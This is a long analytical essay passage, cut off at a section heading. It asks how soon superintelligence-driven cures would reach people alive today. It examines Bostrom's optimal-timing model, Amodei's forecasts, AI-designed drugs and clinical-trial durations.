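# How Quickly Medical Advances from Superintelligence Would Reach People Alive Today

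## What is the claim that slower AI costs living people their lives?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies say they are trying to, and people disagree sharply about whether governments should slow them down. The usual reason for slowing down is that a system far more capable than its makers might escape their control and, at worst, kill everyone. One of the main reasons for hurrying is that superintelligence might lead to medical advances that save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, though he cites no source for the figure. That is about 62 million deaths a year. If superintelligence could cure what kills most of these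 people, then delaying it would mean that some people die who might have been saved.

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People are dying now, in great numbers, mostly of disease and old age.
2. Superintelligence would find cures for disease and treatments for ageing.
3. The cures would come soon after superintelligence did.
4. They would reach most people.
5. So each year by which the world postpones superintelligence costs tens of millions of lives.

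Nobody disputes that people are dying, but the argument's other premises are forecasts, and its conclusion depends on all of them. For example, a cure that takes forty years to reach anybody, or that reaches only the rich, does little for the 62 million people who die each year.

People who make this argument tend to confuse two kinds of waiting, delay and lag. The *launch* is the date when someone puts superintelligence to use, treated here as a single moment for simplicity. A *delay* is a postponement of the launch, for instance by a pause in AI development. The *lag*, L, is the time from the launch until an effective treatment reaches a given person, and *arrival* is the date when it does. *Coverage*, c, is the share of people who receive a treatment within their lifetime.

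Suppose a woman of 80 will die at 88 without a new treatment, and superintelligence is due to launch in four years. If the treatment reaches her two years after launch, she gets it at 86 and survives, but a five-year delay to the launch would push it back to 91, after her death. If the treatment takes ten years to reach her after launch, it would arrive when she was 94 even without a delay, so she would die first either way.

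### From a manifesto to a model

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words praising markets and technology. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he described deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, as a form of murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes more of the passage, in which he says medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could do together. He gives no date there for the cures and doesn't explain how they would reach patients.

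People who discuss AI risk online make the same argument at more length. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. The optimism about cures comes from heads of AI companies such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written about a century's scientific progress in a decade.

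Bostrom's working paper is the most careful version of the claim, and an unexpected one from him. He made his name partly by warning about human extinction, and in 2003 he showed that, because so many people might live in the future, even very long delays to technology could in theory be worth it if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 paper instead takes a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist and gives no weight to people who might exist later. An *impersonal* view counts both. Answering critics on the forum, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the one he endorses all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, more complicated view, and so worth working out separately.

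### The patient on the operating table

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development like to use, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe and nobody alive today is safe. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small and slowly rising chance of dying on any given day. Bypass surgery carries a much larger chance of death during the operation, but gives the patient many healthy years if it works. Whether to operate, and when, depends on things such as the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they care about distant years, and whether a better surgeon might become available if they wait.

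Bypass surgery is a good analogy for a choice between risks. But a patient who survives a bypass leaves the hospital with a mended heart, whereas people who were ill before a successful launch of superintelligence would stay ill until a treatment arrived.

The simplest model in the paper puts numbers on the operation. Suppose the average person now alive has 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age a little over 30; Bostrom rounds.) Suppose too that after a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk for ever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let x be the *catastrophe probability*, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching at once then beats never launching, in expected years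 of life, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general form uses the *mortality hazard*, the chance per year that a living person dies. Write m₀ for the hazard before launch and m₁ for the hazard after a successful one; when a hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by it. Give life before and after launch quality weights q₀ and q₁. The condition becomes

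x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

If life after launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%. Bostrom told a reader that he had "picked" the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily" for illustration, but 700 years would still give a limit of 94%. He told another reader that it would be highly misleading to treat 97% as an acceptable risk. It is the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, under these assumptions and with everything else left out.

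Bostrom's second case matters more for the medical argument. Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because nobody manages to treat ageing itself, so that the average person has 60 years left instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk of killing everyone is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. (It rises to 67% if all 60 years are twice as good as present ones, and to 93% if they are ten times as good.) A 33% risk is still startling to accept, and Bostrom presents the case as evidence that his conclusion survives modest assumptions. It does for someone who thinks the danger is 5%, but someone who puts it at 50% would reach the opposite conclusion, because 20 extra years are too few to justify that risk.

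### When to launch

Now-or-never is a poor description of the choice, since the world could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model asks how long. Let p₀ be the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today, and let safety work shrink it at a steady rate r. (A cut of 10% a year corresponds to r ≈ 0.105.) Expected remaining years of life, for a launch t years from now, are

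E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive on launch day by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Waiting makes a good launch more likely, but the person is less likely to live to see it.

Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best date, and the result has a simple reading. One should go on waiting until the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and launch then. If it is already below that level, one should launch at once. With safety improving by 10% a year the trigger is about 19%, whatever the danger was to begin with. With 50% a year it is about 3%. With 1% a year it is 69%, because when waiting buys almost no safety there is little point in dying while one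 waits. These are some of the delays that follow:

| Yearly cut in catastrophe probability | 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today | 95% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
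| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the cell for 95% danger and 1% progress. A reader on the forum recalculated it as 31.4, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Bostrom then refines the model. With 50% danger and 10% yearly progress, the plain model gives a delay of 9.4 years. Adding a *discount rate* of 3%, meaning that each future year of life counts 3% less than the one before it, lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries then count for much less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the delay drops to 6.7 years. If a person also values the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, it rises to 8.4 years.

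A further model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, no system is capable enough to launch, so safety researchers work on stand-ins. In the second, they can probe the real system directly, and Bostrom expects fast progress for perhaps a year or so, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper therefore isn't an argument against every pause, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a clumsy pause could backfire.

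A forum reader kept Bostrom's plain model but assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Life expectancy changes so slowly around the best delay that a slight departure from the strict person-affecting view can move the launch date by a decade.

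### What the model leaves out

In the formula, the hazard falls from m₀ to m₁ on launch day (L = 0) for everyone alive, regardless of country (c = 1). Bostrom doesn't argue for either value.

He recognizes that clinical trials and worldwide distribution slow medical advances, but his calculation leaves out both obstacles after the launch. He doubts that AI systems just short of general human ability would lower mortality quickly before the launch, since "many medical innovations must pass through extensive clinical trials" and then need more time to reach people on a global scale. On the forum he also wrote that it will be hard for anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence to matter globally if they are expensive.

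Bostrom's paper doesn't show that a superintelligence would remove the delays between discovering a treatment and delivering it. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would accept a very short trial, or it might run the factories itself, but the paper would need to argue for each of these changes. It could also have included a lag after launch without much difficulty. An appendix already lets the mortality hazard take one value in the years before AI becomes capable enough to launch and another during the pause that follows. Bostrom uses this to show that if anti-ageing treatments were coming anyway, people could reasonably put the launch off for much longer. The same method would let the hazard change in stages after launch.

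He might point to a footnote where he grants that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and says the structure of the argument should still hold. I don't think a lag leaves that structure intact.

A gradual launch would spread the danger and the benefit over the same period. With a lag, people face the entire risk of catastrophe at launch but receive the benefit L years later, if they are still alive. Delaying the launch still has a downside, because the benefit arrives a year later for every year of delay. But the lag reduces the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk.

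The model's assumption of a constant death rate before launch is also flawed. A rate of one in forty per year among eight billion people means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million with which the argument began. Most people alive today are fairly young and have decades left, but the model has them dying at an even rate from the start. It therefore overstates how many deaths a delay of a year or two would cause, and understates how fast the losses mount once today's middle-aged people grow old.

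Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and healthy, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off in policy favours launching even earlier. This holds when medical advances reach people soon after launch. If the lag is long, the people with the strongest reason to hurry are also the least likely to survive it, and the poor may well get the advances last. On who would benefit first, Bostrom says only that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, and he leaves wider questions of distribution outside the paper's scope.

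### Whose lives, and who decides

Most of the criticism has been about ethics, including whether "harm" is the right word. When the forum commenter spoke of grave harm to billions, someone replied that slower medical progress is a forgone benefit, since people sue the factory whose fumes gave them cancer but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The commenter answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, and so stops an operation that would have saved you, has harmed you, and that a government that blocks AI companies by force does the same. (The commenter also conceded that the case for speed depends in large part on the danger being low.) Both sides assume that the cure was on its way. The surgeon has a patient on the table and knows what to do, but whether a postponed superintelligence is in a similar position toward someone dying this year depends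 on how long its medical advances would take to reach patients.

Other readers rejected the person-affecting view. One argued that the same reasoning would have told any earlier generation to risk the whole human future on a small chance of living forever. Another noted that because the simple model counts only expected years, it values a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call the second bargain decent. Bostrom replied that killing people might differ morally from letting technology proceed, even where the calculated outcomes match, and that the simple model was never meant to settle what is acceptable.

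The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*. He regards Bostrom's stated restriction to existing people as a way to publish reckless-sounding conclusions and then disown them as mere calculations. He also objects that the models weigh people's well-being but largely ignore their preferences, including the wish, which he shares, that there should be future generations. His most serious objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses to have surgery, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

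Häggström readily concedes the medical point, though. He writes that if a superintelligence does what its makers intend, the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent". He objects to the gamble but does not dispute the size or timing of the benefit.

One forum reader questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life, since only the rich might be able to buy the treatments, some countries might be shut out, and therapies might spread slowly. The reader gave the example of only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires living for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the probability of catastrophe above which a launch would shorten average remaining life would fall from 97% to roughly one in 80,000.

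## How much faster could superintelligence make the discovery of treatments?

In Bostrom's formula, everyone benefits from superintelligence on the day it launches. The best-known argument that the real delay would be short comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

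Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a system that outthinks Nobel laureates in most fields and works many times faster than a person. Such a system would be less capable than a superintelligence. Some readers think this starting point makes him too cautious, because the system could go on to build much smarter successors. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less once other things are holding research back.

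He thinks medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infections and cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by at least 95%. He expects Alzheimer's disease to become preventable, but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. Someone who has dementia at launch might therefore gain little, even if they live through the whole period of rapid progress.

### Why ten times faster and not a hundred

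Amodei starts from the economic idea that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce, and asks what would still limit biology if intelligence were plentiful. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Biologists also lack enough clean data to separate one cause from the thousands of others acting at the same time. The body's complexity makes it hard to alter one part of its chemistry and predict the result. Rules made by people are another limit, including the paperwork around clinical trials, some of which he considers unnecessary. He expects these limits to be strict at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

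In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He also argues that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, he writes, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI scientists could pursue them at once.

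The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because greater intelligence might have saved a good part of the 25 years between the first observation and gene editing, but certainly not all of it. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In the early 2000s the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found fragments of viruses between the repeats, and in 2007 other scientists showed by experiment that the sequences worked as an immune system. Gene editing followed about five years later. Mojica made his discovery by searching databases, which an AI could do tirelessly, but he could only match the fragments to viruses that other laboratories had already sequenced.

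Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because scientists must go through several rounds of experiments and equipment building to learn what they can't work out by logic alone. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He is more optimistic than most doctors about clinical trials. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could arguably have done it in two. He concludes that a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

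### More treatments, or sooner ones

*Throughput* is the number of treatments that reach patients each year. *Latency* is the time each treatment takes, from the start of the search until the first patients can have it. Throughput can rise tenfold while each treatment takes as long as before. Amodei's claim of a tenfold increase in discoveries is about throughput. Patients who are ill at launch need low latency, because any treatment that researchers start looking for on launch day will take at least that long to reach them.

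Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover (including tests on cells and animals), seven years to go through human trials, and one year for regulators to review. These round numbers are realistic. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* puts the whole process at 10 to 12 years, and OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials.

| | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Total if the first drug fails its trials and the second works |
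|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 7 years | 1 year | 12 years | 23 years |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 years | 1 year | 8 years | 15 years |
| Instant discovery, trials halved | 0 | 3.5 years | 1 year | 4.5 years | 8 years |

Even if discovery took no time, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested AI could compress a decade of drug discovery into weeks. If he is right and nothing else changes, patients would still wait about eight years. They might wait longer. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* repeats an X user's calculation that the 20 drugs most recently approved in the United States took an average of 14 years to go from the first human test to approval.

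Anthropic wants to make the whole research and development timeline in the life sciences ten times shorter, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). That would shorten a 12-year timeline to about 14 months. If discovery took no time and review still took a year, the trials would have to fit into about ten weeks.

So far, AI has mostly shortened the time spent on writing. HotNews.ro's *Un mare jucător din AI își adaptează chatbotul* reported in October 2025 that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time it spends on clinical-trial documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That is a large gain for the people who write the documents, but ten weeks is less than 2% of 12 years.

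Throughput still matters a great deal. Suppose 50 new drugs reach patients each year, which is roughly the number that American regulators approve, and suppose superintelligence finds ten times as many good ones from the day of launch. With eight years of trials and review, patients would go on getting 50 a year from the old pipeline for eight years and would then get 500 a year. Over the first decade that makes 1,400 new drugs instead of 500. If superintelligence also halved the length of the trials, the 500-a-year period would start after four and a half years, and the decade's total would be nearly 3,000. (This assumes that ten times as many people would volunteer for trials.)

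High throughput also lets researchers test many drugs for the same disease at once. If each candidate has a 10% chance of working, testing 22 side by side gives a 90% chance of at least one success, and testing 44 gives a 99% chance. Researchers would then seldom have to wait for one trial to fail before starting another. These figures hold only if the candidates fail for different reasons. If all 44 rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will all fail, and the next attempt will start years later with a better theory.

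Amodei's forecast is most vulnerable to long trials. He allows for "a few tries" at each problem, and at a year per try, three tries fit easily into five years. With seven-year trials, a drug that works the first time takes eight years, and one that works on the second try arrives in year 15. So he could be right about discovery and still be wrong by a decade about when the cures arrive.

AI could help medicine even if its cures took years to arrive. If human scientists alone would cure most cancers in 2200, and AI that arrived in 2035 brought the cure forward to 2045, patients would wait ten years after 2035 instead of 165. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead by 2200, so only the earlier cure could help them. But many people who are old or ill today would die before 2045 too. Amodei's father died of hepatitis C a few years before effective antiviral drugs became available, according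 to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

Superintelligence could help some patients sooner by starting with existing drugs. When it arrives, thousands of drugs will already be in trials, and thousands more will be on sale for other diseases. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to look for existing drugs that might work against COVID and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. The researchers didn't need to invent a molecule, and doctors already knew a good deal about the drug's safety. It is hard to guess how much such searches could do for cancer or dementia, since researchers have been trying old drugs on both for decades, though without a superintelligence to choose them.

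### The argument over Amodei's dates

In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing the equivalent of ten years of scientific progress every year, IBTimes UK reports. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around scientific research. This doesn't refute his essay, which predicts that pace only after powerful AI arrives. But the last two obstacles have little to do with how intelligent the AI is, so a more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically remove them.

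Amodei's public forecasts nevertheless became bolder. In August he wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years, "as crazy as it may sound", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. In a video for prospective shareholders that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin, 2026).

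This is a stronger claim than the one in the essay. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI and had different goals for each of the four diseases. The new deadline falls before November 2036, regardless of when powerful AI arrives. A disease also becomes a relic only when people stop getting it or dying of it, which requires treating nearly everyone. If trials and review took eight years, the drugs that ended cancer would have to enter human trials by late 2028, or by spring 2032 if they took four and a half. Neither date leaves time to make the drugs or get them to patients.

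Karl Lauterbach, a doctor who was Germany's health minister until 2025, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. That claim is hard to defend about a technology nobody has seen, but the dates above show why a doctor would make it. Anthropic's formal documents are more cautious than its chief executive. Constantin reports that in their letter to investors, the founders say AI will speed up biology and medicine, "potentially" curing major diseases, but give no date.

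Several other critics questioned Amodei's motives as well as his timing. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour thought these were "insane things to say in an IPO pitch", Kalinic reports, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the promises unfavourably with those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. Amodei does have a large financial interest in the forecast, but he held roughly the same view two years before the share sale. In August 2026 he called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring".

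The most quoted rebuttal came from Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who was responding to an unnamed technology leader rather than to Amodei's video. Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It* reports that Leiden said "That's complete BS" after the leader told him AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. His evidence, NDTV reports, is that Vertex tried roughly 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug on its own. This is fair evidence about the AI of recent years, but weak evidence about a system that outthinks every chemist at Vertex. The same is true of the complaint by Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol that current models lack a deep causal understanding of biology.

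Dave Ricks, who runs the drugmaker Eli Lilly, called Amodei's forecast amazing but unlikely, Kalinic reports, because "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". In other words, the slowest step is comparing patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, which takes as long as the patients take to improve or get worse. Amodei answers that trials can quickly show that a drug works if it works very well. He is probably right about infections and fast-growing cancers. But a trial of a pill to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would have to wait for people without the pill to fall ill, even if the pill worked perfectly. Researchers could avoid that wait only if they found an earlier sign of the disease that regulators trusted.

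Anthropic's own staff sound more like Ricks than like the video. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, told Reuters in September 2026 that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work", and that using AI to automate that work was at a very early stage. Anthropic has built its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports, and wants Claude to direct robots that run experiments with little human help. At an event in June, the company also announced its own search for drugs against neglected diseases. R&D World notes that it didn't say what it would do with promising candidates once they were ready for human trials. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of Novo Nordisk, who had spent more than three decades helping to turn a gut hormone into Ozempic, was on stage with Amodei that day.

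### What has happened to drugs that AI helped design

Drug companies have used AI to choose and design molecules for about ten years. The record of these systems shows which parts of the process get shorter when AI improves the search, though it can't show how good a superintelligence's drugs would be, because these systems are far weaker.

A closely watched example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI first to choose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. By the company's account, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual several years.

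*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's phase 2a trial, an early test in a small number of patients. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The main purpose was to check safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

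A rise is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse. But the plausible range was 11 to 186 millilitres for the high dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo, so the ranges overlap. Lung capacity is also a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement used in place of what patients care about, which here is staying alive and being able to breathe. Only a much larger and longer trial could show whether the drug helps with either. Insilico announced its molecule in February 2021, after 18 months of discovery, and the results appeared in June 2025. Preparation and testing had taken more than four years by then, and the biggest trial was still to run.

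Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, got further. The American companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with physics calculations and machine learning, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large final tests before a company asks for approval. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how much of the design one credits to the software. Other candidates did worse, such as BenevolentAI's eczema cream, which failed in 2023 to relieve itching and inflammation better than a placebo. HotNews.ro reported that no drug discovered by AI had won approval by October 2025 and that many had failed in trials. In November 2026, NDTV still reported that none had achieved full clinical adoption.

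Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded, or 88%, against a historical rate of roughly 40 to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, the pattern makes sense, because chemists understand fairly well what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, so software can learn it. Whether blocking a given protein will help a sick person depends on biology that nobody understands well yet.

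If superintelligence did understand it, the difference would show in phase 2. Neerav Kaushal, who works on AI and molecular biology at Michigan Technological University, told CBS News that the point of AI is to get down into the right valley, not just to get down the mountain faster. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 40% to 80% would double the number of drugs that succeed in the same number of trials, and fewer patients would lose years to failures. But each successful drug's trial would take as long as before unless the drug was also much more effective.

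The AI behind these drugs already exists and is much narrower than superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence needn't stop anyone from using or improving such tools, so only the extra progress from superintelligence should count as a loss from waiting. People disagree about how much extra progress that would be. A general system could run whole research programmes, whereas narrow tools help with single steps. A narrow system that excelled at designing viruses would also be dangerous, so a government that slowed AI down for safety might well restrict some medical tools too.

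### Could laboratories or simulations replace patients?

Sceptics of quick cures make two objections more basic than the length of any trial. The first is that AI lacks the data it would need. AI learned to write and draw from billions of examples that companies copied from the internet, but no comparable collection exists for the human body, and reading every paper on biology would be a poor substitute. To model disease in detail, AI would need measurements taken over time from many people with different ages, ancestries and illnesses, and privacy laws rightly make those hard to collect.

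The other objection is that feedback on treatments is slow. Companies improved their chatbots by having people rate the answers, which takes seconds. It may take years to see whether a treatment helped, and rare side effects may take longer to appear.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual counterexample, and it supports both sides. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, far more than chemists could have worked out in the laboratory. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. DeepMind could also check predictions against known shapes straight away, which is possible for few questions about sick people.

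A superintelligence could make its own data on cells and tissues instead of waiting for it, which would probably produce many more candidate drugs. Optimists point out that it could run trillions of tiny experiments on human tissue grown on chips, test cancer treatments on zebrafish engineered to develop tumours within two to four weeks, and try repairs on some of the bodies that more than 20,000 people a year leave to science. These experiments would be less useful for learning whether treatments work in living people. Biologists doubled the lifespan of a tiny worm by changing a single gene in 1993, but more than thirty years later no doctor can prescribe anything that does the same for people. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and nearly all of those had looked promising in cells or animals.

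Superintelligence could in principle run a decades-long trial in an afternoon by simulating the body atom by atom, but this would take far more computing power than even a specialized supercomputer has. *Anton 3* (Shaw et al., 2021) describes a supercomputer built for such simulations, which can follow a million atoms for about 100 millionths of a second per day of computing. A human cell has something like 100 trillion atoms. At that rate, simulating one cell for one day would take about 10¹⁷ days, and a body has tens of trillions of cells.

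A superintelligence would look for shortcuts, just as forecasters predict the weather without tracking every molecule of air. Sceptics say that forecasters have reliable equations for how air flows in bulk, whereas biologists have no equivalent for how a liver or an immune system behaves. Superintelligence might find such equations, but it would need experiments to do so, and more experiments to convince others that they were right.

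Existing simulations of cells have had mixed results. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr et al., 2012) presents a model of the entire life cycle of a bacterium with 525 genes, built with data from more than 900 publications. That was a landmark, but a human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and cells in a body constantly affect one another. More recently, companies and universities have trained large AI models on data from millions of human cells to predict what happens when a gene is switched on or off. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven such models. When two genes were changed at once, none predicted the result better than adding together the known effects of changing each gene alone.

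Simulation has replaced real experiments in at least one narrow area. In 2008 American regulators accepted a computer model of blood sugar, with 300 virtual patients, in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. The model works partly because doctors have measured glucose and insulin in real people for decades. The body also responds to insulin within minutes or hours, so the modellers could check their predictions quickly. The regulators still required manufacturers to test the pumps on people before selling them.

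## How long does it take to test a treatment in people?

Computer models can't yet replace testing in people, so every new drug still goes through human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 tests effectiveness, and phase 3 compares the drug with the standard treatment (Our World in Data, *Average clinical trial study length, by phase*, 2025), or with a placebo if there isn't one. Companies sometimes merge two consecutive phases, and after approval they may run a phase 4 trial to look for long-term effects.

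The lengths in the table below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American trade group BIO and its partners, and include the gaps between phases. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which is based on 10,954 attempts to develop a particular drug for a particular disease between 2014 and 2023.

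| Stage | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| Whole process | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

Other counts give similar totals. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, puts the median time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10 years in 2025. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). For drugs that American regulators approved between 2014 and 2018, CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue* reports an average of 89.8 months in trials and 11.7 in review, or about eight and a half years in total. So the round figure of eight years for trials and review is somewhat too low.

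At a success rate of 6.7%, researchers who wanted a 90% chance of at least one approval would have to start 34 programmes side by side, compared with 22 at 10%. The odds are worse for the diseases that kill most people. Chancellor gives 6.0% for heart and circulatory disease, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease, compared with 19.1% for blood diseases. IQVIA Institute (2024), using a different database, gives a slightly higher overall rate of 10.8% in 2023.

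Chancellor's overall success rate was 10.4% in 2014, and the fall since then is partly good news. In 2006–08 more than 75% of drugs passed phase 1, and now fewer than 40% do. Companies used to treat phase 1 as a safety check on healthy volunteers. Now they often enrol patients, look for early signs that the drug works, and drop the drug if they see none, which saves years of larger trials.

In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) finds no effect of AI on overall speed so far. He does report that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in phase 1, far more than at similar companies without AI. In phase 2 they did no better than the others, which fits the earlier count of AI-discovered molecules. Roland warns that the sample is small.

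### Where the ten years go

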